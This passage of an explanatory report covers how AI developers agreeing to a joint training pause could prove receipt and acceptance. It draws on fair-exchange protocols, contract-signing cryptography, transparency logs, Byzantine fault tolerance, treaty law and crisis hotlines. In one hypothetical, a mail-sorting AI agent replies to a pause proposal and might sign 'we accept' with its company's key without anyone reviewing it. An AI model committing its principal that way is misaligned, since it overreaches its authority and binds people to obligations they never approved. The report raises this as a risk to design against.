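B's chief executive, an assistant, a piece of software or a thief may have used the key. Even if the chief executive used it, she may not have read the text, and B may still keep training during the pause. A can reduce the doubt about authority by asking B beforehand, through a separate channel, which key B will use for this commitment and who controls it.

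A receipt also has to identify what arrived. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) points out that the receipt for an ordinary certified letter doesn't certify its contents, so the recipient can claim that the envelope held something else. B's receipt should therefore include the hash of A's text. It should also state whether B accepts the text or has only received it.

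The time of arrival is harder to prove. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner note in *Fair Exchange* that only the recipient knows when something arrived. If B claims that A's notice came a day after the deadline, A can't refute this with its own records, because they show only when the notice left.

### Who signs first?

Companies A and B each want the other's signed acceptance. If A signs first, B can keep A's signature without sending its own. Computer scientists call this the fair exchange problem. A protocol (a set of rules for the exchange) is fair if either both companies get what they wanted or neither does.

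A could sign a conditional commitment to pause on 1 March if B signs the same text. B can't hold A to this without committing itself too, but B can choose when to sign. Torabi Dashti and Mauw's *Fair Exchange* illustrates this drawback with a property sale. The seller signs a letter that transfers the property, and commits the buyer to paying, as soon as the buyer signs it. This is fair, but until the buyer chooses to sign, the seller can't sell to anyone else and doesn't know when the property will stop being his.

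A would be in the same position. B could see how its next training run turned out before deciding on 28 February, while A had to plan for B either signing or not signing. A deadline for B's signature would limit the wait, but A and B could then disagree about whether B met it.

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that no fixed sequence of messages solves the problem if a third party isn't involved. As Torabi Dashti and Mauw present it, the argument goes like this:

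1. Suppose A first has everything it needs to prove B's acceptance after message number n. B must have sent that message, because A can't learn anything new from its own.
2. B first has everything it needs after some other message, which A must have sent. The two numbers can't be the same, since each message goes to only one company.
3. One company therefore has its proof before the other does. If it stops there, the other never gets a proof.

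This holds even if every message arrives on time, as long as one company may cheat. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for companies that don't cheat but may crash, with no limit on how long messages take. They showed that a fair exchange protocol could be used to reach consensus, which Fischer, Lynch and Paterson had already proved impossible under those conditions. *Impossibility results on fair exchange* (2010) proves that even with a time limit on messages, there is no solution unless the parties can identify someone they all trust from the start.

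Fair exchange is closely related to the problem of lost acknowledgements. Two generals could use a fair exchange to agree on a time of attack, but they cannot reach agreement if messages may go missing, so fair exchange must also be impossible under those conditions, even between honest parties. Both problems arise from the last message, which the enemy may capture in the generals' case and the other company may withhold in an exchange.

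### A third party for every exchange, or only for disputes

If A and B both trust a third party, T, the simplest solution is for each to send T its signed text by a deadline. T forwards the texts if both arrive and abandons the exchange if only one does. T can also compare the texts before forwarding them, so that neither company gives away its signature on terms the other hasn't accepted.

Torabi Dashti and Mauw consider this inefficient, because T has to take part in every exchange and can become a bottleneck or a target for attack. They prefer "optimistic" protocols, in which T acts only if something goes wrong. Their reasoning suits online shops, where T might have to handle millions of sales, but it seems much weaker for half a dozen AI developers signing one text. The developers might worry more about letting T see an unfinished agreement, or about T being unavailable on the day of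 the deadline.

Even, Goldreich and Lempel describe an intermediate arrangement, in which a "cancellation center" normally does nothing. A sends its signature, and B replies with its own. If B doesn't reply within a reasonable time, A cancels through the center. A signed contract binds the parties only if neither has canceled it within a stated period.

### The optimistic protocol, message by message

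In the late 1990s, N. Asokan, Victor Shoup and Michael Waidner designed the best-known optimistic protocol for signing contracts. *Contract-Signing Protocols* (Mitchell, 2008) sets out its four messages. A and B must first agree on the text, on who T is and on each other's public keys.

1. A picks a secret random number. It sends B a signed message with the text, the name of T, both public keys and the hash of A's number.
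2. B picks its own secret number. It sends A a signed message that contains A's whole first message and the hash of B's number.
3. A reveals its number to B.
4. B reveals its number to A.

Each company can check the other's number by calculating its hash. The finished contract consists of the two signed messages and both numbers. The first message alone isn't a contract, even though it contains the text and A's signature, because B doesn't yet have A's number.

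If an expected message doesn't come, the company that is waiting can do the following:

| Who is waiting | Missing message | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | Nothing, since it has no obligations |
| A | 2 | Ask T to abort |
| B | 3 | Ask T to resolve |
| A | 4 | Ask T to resolve |

To abort, A signs a request that includes its first message. If nobody has asked T to resolve the exchange, T marks it as aborted and gives A a signed abort token. To resolve, either company sends T the first two messages, which show that both companies were willing. If the exchange hasn't been aborted, T signs the two messages together, creating a replacement contract that is as valid as the ordinary one. T acts on whichever request arrives first and gives the same answer to every later one, so it must keep a permanent record.

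Shmatikov and Mitchell explain in *Analysis of a Fair Exchange Protocol* that A can't be sure of being able to withdraw after sending the first message. B can write the second message, keep it from A and take both messages to T. If B reaches T before A's request to abort does, A is bound without ever having heard from B. A finds out when it asks for an abort token and gets a replacement contract instead.

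An abort token also doesn't prove that there is no contract. A could complete all four steps with B and then ask T to abort. T wouldn't know about the completed exchange, so it would issue the token, and A would have both a token and a contract. If A showed the token to the monitor, the monitor would still need to ask B whether B had a contract.

The protocol requires every message between T and either A or B to arrive eventually, but sets no limit on how long that may take. Torabi Dashti and Mauw argue that eventual delivery is a realistic assumption, because a company can keep resending a message or can use the post if its computer network fails. Eventual delivery is good enough for a sale, but a replacement contract that arrives in April is too late for a pause that starts on 1 March.

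A and B would therefore also need a time limit. Suppose messages to or from T take at most two days, and each company that lacks a complete contract on 22 February writes to T that day. T receives every request by 24 February, and its answers arrive by 26 February. If both companies follow the protocol, they then have the same outcome, and each knows that the other has it. This is the timestamped common knowledge described earlier, and A and B have it three days before the pause.

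Shmatikov and Mitchell used a program that tries every sequence of events in a small model of the protocol, and found two attacks. In one, a dishonest company gets a valid contract, while the honest company can only get a replacement contract that is inconsistent with it. In the other, an intruder resends A's messages later, so that B commits itself to an old contract. They prevented both attacks by having A sign the third message and include the hash of B's number in it. A and B could also guard against replays by putting the effective date in the text, because B would then notice if someone sent it last year's pause agreement.

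T could cheat too, for example by giving A an abort token and B a replacement contract. But T has to sign both documents, so the companies could prove the fraud by presenting them together. They could do this sooner if T published its decisions in a public log.

### Showing a half-finished offer to a rival

After the first message, B has A's signed offer to pause training. B could show it to a third developer, C, which might plan a product launch for the weeks when A had stopped training. C might also offer B a better deal for turning A down. Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie (1999), in *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing*, warn that one party may not intend to sign and may only want the other's offer as "leverage for another contract".

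A protocol is abuse-free if neither party can ever prove to an outsider that it has the power to decide whether the contract goes ahead. One solution is a private contract signature, which proves that either A signed the contract or someone who knows B's secret key made the signature. B knows that it didn't make the signature itself, so it can be sure that A did. An outsider, C, can't be sure, because B could have made it. B can check in advance, without contacting the trusted third party T, that T can turn the private signature into an ordinary one.

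A and B first exchange private signatures and then ordinary ones. Until A sends its ordinary signature, B can tell C that A wants to pause but can't prove it. The regulator can't verify A's offer then either, but it has little need to until the agreement is complete.

Abuse-free signing hides an advantage that optimistic protocols can't eliminate. In the four-message protocol, once A has B's reply, A can either continue or ask T to abort, because T doesn't know that B replied. B can no longer withdraw. A could spend a few days looking at its latest training results before deciding, and B could stop this only by going to T. Mitchell presents a theorem that every fair optimistic protocol that lets both parties finish without waiting indefinitely gives one party a similar advantage if the other waits a little before contacting the third party.

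This is a good reason for developers to send their signatures through T from the start. Each would have to decide by the deadline without seeing the other's signature. The process would be slower, but that matters little for an agreement that the companies sign once.

### Signing a little at a time

A and B could also avoid the last-message problem by committing themselves gradually. In *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues, 1990), the parties exchange a series of partial commitments, so that neither is ever much more committed than the other.

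In a simplified version, A signs a statement that it is bound with a probability of 1%, B does the same, A raises its probability to 2%, and so on up to 100%. If the exchange breaks off, a judge draws a number from 1 to 100. If A has reached 60% and B 59%, both are bound if the number is 59 or less, only A is bound if it is 60, and neither is bound if it is higher. The risk that only one company is bound is therefore 1%. The judge's number serves the same purpose as the secret threshold in Varghese and Lynch's protocol.

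An earlier conference paper, also called *A fair protocol for signing contracts*, sets a stricter standard. If one party has obtained the other's signature, the probability that the other has obtained the first party's must be close to 1. Equal steps don't meet this standard at the beginning, when A has reached 1% and B is still at 0%. The companies would have to start with a very low probability and multiply it by a fixed factor with each message. If they started at one in a million and kept the conditional probability at 99% or more after the first message, they would need about 1,375 further messages to reach certainty.

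Software could send those messages quickly. But A and B would still need to trust the judge, and Garay and colleagues object that the judge must also be able to tell when the exchange has ended. A company also seems unlikely to shut down its largest training run because a judge drew the number 59.

Even, Goldreich and Lempel use a different gradual method, which doesn't need a judge. The parties reveal the secrets that make up their signatures one bit at a time, so each always needs about the same amount of computation to work out the rest. If B stops just after receiving a bit from A, A needs about twice as much computation as B to finish. The method assumes both have roughly equal computing power, which may not be true of AI developers. If B's computers were ten times as fast as A's, B might finish in a day and A in 20 days, by which time the effective date could have passed.

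### When the law counts a message as received

Cryptography can show what someone signed, but A may also need a court or regulator to accept that its notice arrived. The best-known international rules come from UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law. Under Article 10 of its Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts (2005), a message counts as received once the recipient can retrieve it at an address it has designated. At any other address, the recipient must also know that the message was sent there.

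"Received" in this sense means delivery as the term is used here, since the message only has to reach the designated address, and nobody has to read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, explicitly provides that a record can be received even if no individual knows it has arrived.

The choice of address can therefore matter more than when a message arrives. The UN convention covers contracts and wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's email to Services Australia. Under its rule, though, if the agency hadn't designated its tip-off address for such messages, the email would arguably have counted as received only when the security team saw it the next day. If A and B each designate an address for messages about the pause, neither can use an unread inbox as an excuse, and each has a reason to make sure someone checks its inbox.

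Article 14 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996), a template for national laws, lets a sender make its message conditional on an acknowledgement, so that the message has no effect until the acknowledgement arrives. This protects A if its proposal is lost, but B can't tell whether its acknowledgement got through. An acknowledgement also creates a presumption that B received the message, but not that the text B received matches the text A sent. A can show that they match if B signs a receipt containing a hash of the text it received.

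The European Union has a more complete system for proving delivery. Its eIDAS Regulation covers electronic registered delivery services, which work like registered post. Under Article 43, a court can't reject evidence from such a service merely because it is electronic. If the service is "qualified", the court presumes that:

- the data is unchanged;
- the identified sender sent it;
- the identified addressee received it;
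- the recorded times of sending and receipt are accurate.

B could still challenge any of these points, but it would have to produce evidence. Article 44 sets the requirements for qualified services. The provider must identify the sender with a high level of confidence and identify the addressee before handing over the data. It must also protect the data against undetected changes and record the times with a qualified timestamp. The 2024 revision of eIDAS kept the presumptions in Article 43 and added rules to Article 44 on technical standards and making different providers' services work together.

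With such a service, an independent provider would record the time of arrival, which otherwise only the recipient knows. The service would also prevent B from claiming that A had sent a different text. But the addressee can be a company, so the evidence may show only that B's account collected the message. It doesn't show that the chief executive saw it or that B agreed.

### A message that only an AI agent opened

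Suppose A sends its proposal to B through a qualified service. An AI agent that sorts B's mail opens the proposal, files it under "industry initiatives" and replies, "Thank you, we have received your proposal and look forward to working together." No person at B reads the proposal or the reply.

A can prove when the exact text reached B's account, which is enough for many legal purposes. But delivery to the account is still not receipt by B, and A would be wrong to pause because of the friendly reply.

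The case is harder if the agent writes "we accept" and signs with B's key. A can't dismiss this just because a machine wrote it. Under Article 12 of the 2005 UN convention, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) also attributes the system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But the other party can't rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user couldn't reasonably have expected.

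B would probably argue that nobody expects a mail-sorting agent to halt the company's largest training runs, and that A should have realised this. A might reply that B gave the agent its signing key. Whoever won, the ruling would come long after the effective date. A court might award A compensation, but it couldn't undo the weeks A had spent pausing alone.

A and B can prevent most of this by agreeing on the procedure before they exchange anything. The text could name one officer at each company who can accept, the key she will use and the deadline, and state that no other reply counts. B would have to keep its officer's key where its agents can't use it, because A would see the same valid signature whoever made it. A could also phone B's officer on a number it already had and ask her to confirm the hash and the effective date.

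## How can a registry show every party the same record?

A can use B's signed acceptance to prove to anyone what B agreed to. In a larger group, though, the others don't know that A has this proof. If five developers each send a signed acceptance to the other four, they exchange 20 letters, and each developer knows only which letters have reached it. A registry (a shared record of who accepted which text, and when) replaces the letters with five entries. Each developer can see all the acceptances and knows that the others can see them too.

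A developer may have access to an entry without having read it, so the text of the pause has to say when everyone must read the registry. Suppose the pause starts on 1 March, and its text closes the registry to new acceptances at noon on 22 February and requires every developer to read it between noon on 24 February and noon on 26 February. If the developers can take for granted that everyone will read the registry in that period, and that it shows everyone the same entries, the five acceptances are common knowledge by noon on 26 February. Each developer then knows that the others have seen what it saw, as it would if the acceptances had been announced to all of them in the same room.

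In practice, a company might fail to read the registry in time. But a company that can't reach the registry knows there is a problem and has two days to keep trying, whereas nobody notices when an email never arrives. If each company still has an independent 1% chance of missing the deadline, one that has read the registry can be about 96% sure that all four others have too. That is well above the 80% that A needs in the example.

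### When the registry shows different records

The other assumption is harder to satisfy. Suppose A and B have both accepted. The registry shows A both acceptances but shows B only B's own. A pauses on 1 March, and B keeps training because it thinks A never accepted.

This fault is called a split view. A rival might have bribed the operator, a hacker might have broken in, or the web server might have sent B an old copy of the page. Signatures on the entries stop the registry from inventing an acceptance, but B still can't tell when one is missing. The public lists of signatories to AI pledges have the same weakness, since a reader can't tell whether other readers see the same list.

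### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

Web security has a similar problem. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the bank. Certificate Transparency is a system of public certificate logs that website owners can check for certificates they never requested. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, described a second version in 2021.

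Each log is append-only, meaning that the operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The log arranges the hashes of its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row is the hash of the two below it. With four entries, the text of the pause and the acceptances of A, B and C, the tree looks like this:

```
             root
            /    \
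         h01      h23
        /   \    /   \
      h0    h1  h2    h3
      |     |   |     |
     text   A   B     C
```

Here h1 is the hash of A's acceptance, h01 is the hash of h0 and h1 together, and the root is the hash of h01 and h23 together. Changing a single letter in any entry changes the root. The operator signs a summary that contains the root, the number of entries and the time.

To prove that the log includes A's acceptance, the operator only has to supply h0 and h23. A calculates h1 from its own copy of the acceptance, combines it with h0 to get h01, and combines that with h23 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the acceptance is in the log. An inclusion proof for a log with a million entries would need only 20 hashes.

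A consistency proof shows that a later version of a log extends an earlier one. Before C accepted, the log had three entries, and its root was the hash of h01 and h2. The operator now supplies h01, h2 and h3. A recalculates the old root from h01 and h2, and the new root from all three. If both match the signed summaries, the first three entries haven't changed. If the operator had deleted A's acceptance in the meantime, h01 would be different, and no set of hashes could produce both roots.

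With only half a dozen acceptances, the developers don't need these proofs. Each developer could download the whole log and calculate the root itself, which is also the simplest way to check that its copy is complete.

Certificate logs may also add entries with a delay. When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, called the maximum merge delay. The summary that the log shows readers can also be as old as this delay, so the IETF calculates that an entry can stay invisible for up to twice as long. If the registry has a merge delay of one day, an acceptance from just before noon on 22 February might not appear until noon on 24 February, so the developers in the example wait until then to look.

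### Why valid proofs can hide a split view

Each of these proofs covers only one log, but a dishonest operator can keep two. Suppose the operator shows A a log containing the text, B's acceptance and A's acceptance, but shows B a log containing only the text and B's acceptance. Each log has a correctly signed root, and all its inclusion proofs work.

The operator may not have to contradict itself. B's log is an earlier version of A's, so the operator can add A's acceptance to it on 2 March and give B a valid consistency proof. By then A has been pausing alone for a day. The developers can make this harder by requiring a final entry marked "closed" and acting only on a log that contains it. The operator then has to put "closed" in third place in B's log, where A's log has A's acceptance. No later entry can reconcile the two logs, and their signed summaries together prove that the operator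 cheated.

Someone still has to compare the two summaries. A and B could do it by reading the root to each other over the phone, but then they could just as well confirm their acceptances on the same call. With ten developers there are 45 pairs, so the comparing falls to someone other than the developers.

Independent witnesses can do it by co-signing summaries. A witness keeps the last summary it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the new log extends the old one. A witness that has signed A's version will therefore refuse to sign B's. The developers agree to rely only on summaries with enough witnesses' signatures:

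- If all the witnesses are honest, two signatures out of three are enough. Any two pairs of witnesses have a member in common, who would have had to sign both versions.
- If one witness may be dishonest, the developers need three signatures out of four. Any two groups of three have at least two members in common, and at least one of those is honest. The dishonest witness can't block the pause by refusing to sign, because the other three are enough.

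For a pause between American and Chinese developers, each government could choose a witness, and every summary could require both witnesses' signatures. The registry could then show parties different records only if both witnesses helped. Either witness could stop the pause by not signing, but no developer would then be left pausing alone.

### What Certificate Transparency has caught

Certificate Transparency has a good record of exposing false entries. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a preliminary certificate for google.com that a Symantec-owned authority had issued without Google's request. Developers could use a registry in the same way. If a thief or a mail-sorting agent used A's key to accept a pause, A's officer could see the entry and object before 1 March. But someone has to monitor the entries, because the logs don't check whether certificates are legitimate.

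The system has also caught faulty logs. In 2021, a single bit changed in one entry of a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, so the log's signed summary no longer matched its contents. Outside monitors noticed, and DigiCert opened a replacement log. The change was probably accidental, but the same check would have exposed an operator who altered an entry deliberately.

Neither case was a split view. The IETF's 2021 document describes comparing summaries, which it calls "gossip", as an active area of research and doesn't specify a method. The precedent therefore gives stronger support for keeping an honest history than for showing everyone the same one. Late detection is also less useful for AI commitments than for certificates. A browser maker can still stop trusting an authority months after it issues a false certificate, but discovering a split view in April doesn't help a company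 that has paused alone since 1 March.

Browsers can reject certificates that aren't in a Certificate Transparency log, which gives website owners a reason to submit theirs. The developers could likewise agree that an acceptance doesn't count unless it is in the registry, even if it was emailed in good faith.

### Receipts for any signed statement

In June 2026 the IETF published a more general design called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). It is meant for software suppliers, who sign statements about their products, but it can record signed statements about anything. A service checks each statement's signature, adds the statement to a log and returns a signed receipt. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of these receipts, which can contain inclusion or consistency proofs.

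SCITT has some advantages for a joint pause. A service has to register a statement before it releases the receipt, so A would get proof of inclusion instead of a promise. Anyone can check the receipt offline. A could also register the same acceptance with several services and attach all their receipts, so it wouldn't depend on a single operator. And a service can refuse statements that don't meet its published registration policy, which might require each statement to be signed with the key of the developer's named officer.

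SCITT also requires that everyone with access to the log see the same entries in the same order. It leaves the method to whoever builds the service, so the developers would still have to arrange for witnesses.

A receipt can mislead someone who relies on it alone. If B accepts on 10 February and withdraws on 20 February, it registers a second statement that supersedes the first, but A may still hold a valid receipt for the acceptance. Steele and colleagues' standard does not cover revoking receipts, so after the registry closes, A has to check the log for later statements from B. The IETF also cautions that registering a statement proves only that the issuer made it, and the issuer may be lying.

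Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud's (2026) *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* describes the common interface through which programs would register statements, and it was still a draft in May 2026. Another draft submitted to the IETF would use SCITT to record what an AI agent did, for whom and under which policy. Such a record could help settle whether B's officer or B's mail-sorting agent had accepted a pause.

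### Several registrars, some of whom lie

Developers in rival countries may not agree on a single registrar. They could instead use several, each with its own copy of the record, but the registrars would have to agree with one another even if some of them lied. In 1982 Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease called this the Byzantine generals problem. Without signatures, tolerating f liars requires at least 3f + 1 registrars in total, so one liar requires four and two require seven.

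Three registrars, X, Y and Z, show why three aren't enough. A gives its answer to X, who passes it on to Y and Z, and they compare what they heard. The honest registrars must all record the same answer, and if X is honest, it must be the answer X gave. Consider two cases:

- **X lies.** X tells Y that A accepted and tells Z that A refused. Z truthfully tells Y, "X told me that A refused."
- **Z lies.** X truthfully tells both that A accepted. Z falsely tells Y, "X told me that A refused."

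Y hears the same thing in both cases, so it has to record the same thing in both. When Z is the liar, Y has to record an acceptance because X is honest, so Y also records an acceptance when X is the liar. By the same reasoning, Z, who heard "refused" from X and "accepted" from Y, records a refusal. The two honest registrars then have different records, which is a split view again.

Adding a fourth registrar, W, solves this. Y, Z and W each take the majority of three reports: what X told it, and what each of the other two says it heard from X. If X lies, the other three are honest and share the same three reports, so they reach the same answer. If Z lies, Y and W each have two true reports and one false one.

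Signatures stop a liar from misreporting what someone else said. If A must sign its reply, X can't turn an acceptance into a refusal. X can withhold the acceptance from Z, but Y can forward it. If A signs both an acceptance and a refusal, the honest registrars find both when they compare records, and can treat A as not having accepted. With signatures, the honest registrars can agree no matter how many of the others lie, as long as messages arrive within a known time.

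They also need time to forward what they receive. If A and X conspire, X can give A's acceptance to Y a minute before the registry closes, too late for Y to send it to Z. Suppose that at most one registrar lies and that messages arrive within a day. The registrars can then use this rule:

| When the acceptance arrives | Signatures it needs |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | A's |
| Day 2 | A's and one other registrar's |
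| Day 3 | A's and two other registrars' |

A registrar that records an acceptance adds its own signature and immediately sends it to the other registrars. If Y first receives the acceptance on day 3 with two registrars' signatures, at least one of those two is honest and has already sent it to everyone. If X gives it to Y late on day 3 with only X's signature, Y rejects it, as everyone else would. The process takes one more day for each additional dishonest registrar.

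Even with signatures, there must be four co-signing witnesses to tolerate one liar, because a developer acts as soon as it has three signatures and doesn't wait for the witnesses to compare what they have signed.

None of these methods guarantees that a record is true. If no signature is required and X tells every registrar the same lie about A, their records will match but be false. For a pause with a few developers, one log with four witnesses seems simpler than several registrars and gives much the same protection.

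### Keeping the terms confidential

Developers may not want to publish the size of the training runs they would stop, or even that they are discussing a pause. A registry can publish less than the full text, but readers can then check less:

| What the registry publishes | What a developer can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The text and the signed acceptances | Who accepted which terms | Whether they will comply |
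| The hash of the text and the signed acceptances | Who accepted the same text, and whether it matches its own copy | The terms, if it has no copy |
| The number of acceptances | Whether its own acceptance is in the log, if it gets an inclusion proof | Who else accepted, and whether each entry comes from a different company |

SCITT lets companies register the hash of a statement that is too sensitive to send. The format for doing so was in its last checks before publication in May 2026, according to IETF's *Final review in markdown* (2026). For developers that have the text, the hash works as well as the text. A regulator without a copy would see that A and B had accepted the same document, but couldn't tell how long a pause it described.

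A hash can also reveal more than the developers intended. If the pause agreement follows a known template with only the date and training run size left blank, 365 dates and 100 sizes give 36,500 possible texts. A rival could hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matched. The developers can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it and sharing the number only with those entitled to read the terms.

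A registry that shows only the number of acceptances hides which companies have refused, and this might make companies more willing to consider the proposal. If six named companies were invited and all six must accept, a count of six is as good as a list of names, as long as someone has checked that none accepted twice. A count of five is much less useful, because it doesn't show which company hasn't accepted.

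Receipts can reveal the count even if the registry doesn't publish it. Steele and colleagues warn that some proofs reveal how many entries the log had at the time. In their example, a receipt from a log of security breaches shows how many breaches came before. If A's receipt shows that its acceptance is the fifth entry in a log that holds only acceptances, A knows that four others accepted first. A developer that wanted to stay uncommitted for as long as possible could ask an early signatory for its receipt and wait to be the last to accept. The registry could avoid this by withholding all receipts until it closes, but each developer would then wait until 22 February for proof that its acceptance had been registered.

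## How do treaties, hotlines and incident reports establish receipt?

States kept shared records of acceptance long before certificate logs existed. A treaty with many members usually names a depositary, a state or organisation that keeps the original text, collects each state's acceptance and tells the others. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. It has been in force since January 1980 and had 118 parties as of February 2026, according to Wikipedia's article of the same name. The convention covers only agreements between states, but developers A and B could copy its rules into a contract.

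### When a treaty counts as accepted

Signing a treaty often doesn't bind a state. The government seeks approval at home and later accepts the treaty with a formal document, usually called an instrument of ratification. Under Article 16 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, this document normally takes effect when the states exchange their instruments or when a state deposits its instrument with the depositary. The states can also agree that sending a notification is enough.

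Exchanging documents in person works well when a treaty has only two parties. The US and Russian foreign ministers brought New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, into force in February 2011 by handing each other their instruments of ratification at a conference in Munich. Each saw the other receive the document, so neither had to acknowledge receipt separately.

Parties that use a depositary never have to meet. Article 76 requires the depositary to be impartial, and Article 77 requires it to check that each instrument is in proper form, inform the other states of it, and tell them when enough states have accepted for the treaty to take effect. Under Article 78, a notice sent through the depositary counts as made once the depositary receives it, but the intended recipient counts as having received it only once the depositary has informed that state.

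A declaration can bind a state long before other states receive notice of it. In March 1994 Cameroon deposited a declaration with the UN accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and it sued Nigeria later that month. The UN took eleven and a half months to send copies of the declaration to other states, and Nigeria objected that it hadn't known about the declaration. In 1998 the Court ruled against Nigeria. It held that Article 78 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties only governs how notices are sent, while Articles 16 and 24 govern when a state is bound. The Court applied the same principle to Cameroon's declaration, so depositing it was enough.

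This would be a bad rule for a pause. If six developers adopted it, the sixth acceptance would bind all six as soon as it reached the depositary, even though the other five might not know about it yet. Most treaties reduce this problem with a delay before they take effect. The Vienna Convention took effect 30 days after the 35th state deposited its instrument. But 30 days would have been far too short in Cameroon's case, so A and B would do better to count the delay from the depositary's notice, or to set a deadline for that notice well before the effective date. They would also have to require recipients to acknowledge the notice, because Articles 77 and 78 don't.

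Article 24 lets the parties choose how many acceptances the treaty needs. If they don't choose, every state that negotiated the treaty has to accept, so each acceptance is conditional on the others and each state has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and thirty years later it still hasn't. The Paris climate agreement needed only 55 parties that together produced at least 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and it entered into force in 2016, less than a year after states adopted it. A pause could use a similar double threshold, for example a number of developers and a share of the world's computing power. Each developer would then have to decide whether to accept a pause that didn't include every other developer.

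### Hotlines, risk centres and a 24-hour rule

Depositaries suit agreements that can wait weeks. For crises, governments have set up faster channels, starting with the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Before the hotline, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its cables to a telegraph company's messenger. The Soviet ambassador recalled that his staff could only pray the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

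The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It set up a teletype link for written messages and made each government responsible for promptly delivering the messages it received to its own leader, so the agreement covered receipt as well as transmission.

The operators take turns testing the line every hour with neutral texts, such as passages from books. Each side therefore expects a test message every two hours, much like a regular "OK", and if one doesn't come, it knows something is wrong with the line before it has anything urgent to send. If the last test arrived but a real message goes unanswered, the cause is probably a person rather than a fault in the line.

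Lawfare reports that leaders used the link during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, among other crises. The agreement has no end date, and the two governments have modernised the equipment several times. But leaders may not use a working line. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said a secure line between the presidents existed but was not in use.

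Routine notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Each country staffs its center around the clock. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must use the centers to announce the launch of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead, giving the planned date, the launch area and the impact area.

A and B could borrow two features of the centres. Arms control notices follow standard formats, so both sides know what each field means, and a translator or tired duty officer is less likely to make a mistake. The satellite links between the centres also have an "orderwire", a separate line that operators can use to check that a message came through. An operator's confirmation shows only that the message reached the centre.

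The 1987 and 1988 agreements have outlasted many of the notifications the centres once carried. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 but promised to keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired in February 2026.

None of these arrangements sets a general deadline for replying, but the International Health Regulations do. The regulations have been in force since 2007, and their latest amendments took effect in September 2025. When the World Health Organization (WHO) asks a country about a possible outbreak, Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to send "an initial reply to, or acknowledgement of, the request" and to provide whatever information it has. Every country must keep a contact point that the WHO can reach at any time.

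The rule is fairly easy to meet, since a country can satisfy the first part by writing "received, thank you". It also depends on the country's willingness to comply. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January. The 24-hour deadline still helped, because the WHO could tell that the answer was late without having to guess how long to allow.

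### A rocket that Russia had been told about

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket was large for this kind of research and climbed to about 1,450 kilometres. The crew of a Russian early-warning radar thought it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

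The alert went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin, who activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear strike. The Russian military tracked the rocket for several minutes before determining that it would land far from Russia. It came down near Svalbard, in the Arctic Ocean, 24 minutes after launch. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake, and some suspect that Yeltsin opened the briefcase partly for show.

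Weeks earlier, Norway's foreign ministry had notified neighbouring countries, including Russia, of the launch, as it was supposed to. The notice gave a period of several weeks instead of a day because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. It reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it on to the radar crew.

The failure was therefore one of receipt, because the message went to an office that had no use for it and never reached the people who needed it. If Norway had asked for an acknowledgement, the Russian foreign ministry could have sent one in good faith and the radar crew would still have been surprised. An acknowledgement from the early-warning command itself might have helped, as might a second notice on the morning of the launch, when the information would have been easiest to use and remember.

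### A call that China declined

In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The US government said it was for spying, and China said it was a weather balloon blown off course. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February, and the Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two defence ministries had shared a telephone link since 2008.

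On 7 February the Pentagon announced that China had declined the request for a call. Two days later the Chinese defence ministry confirmed this, saying the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

The technology worked, and the request reached officials with the authority to answer it. Acceptance failed because China chose not to talk, so a better telephone or hourly test calls would have made no difference.

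After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, US officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. They knew they hadn't gotten through, but they couldn't tell whether their counterparts were avoiding them, waiting for instructions or hard to find.

China has also suspended talks in protest. The two militaries have met since 1998 under an agreement on safety at sea. Those meetings stopped in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The channel was therefore closed during the week of the balloon.

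### The US-China channel for AI incidents

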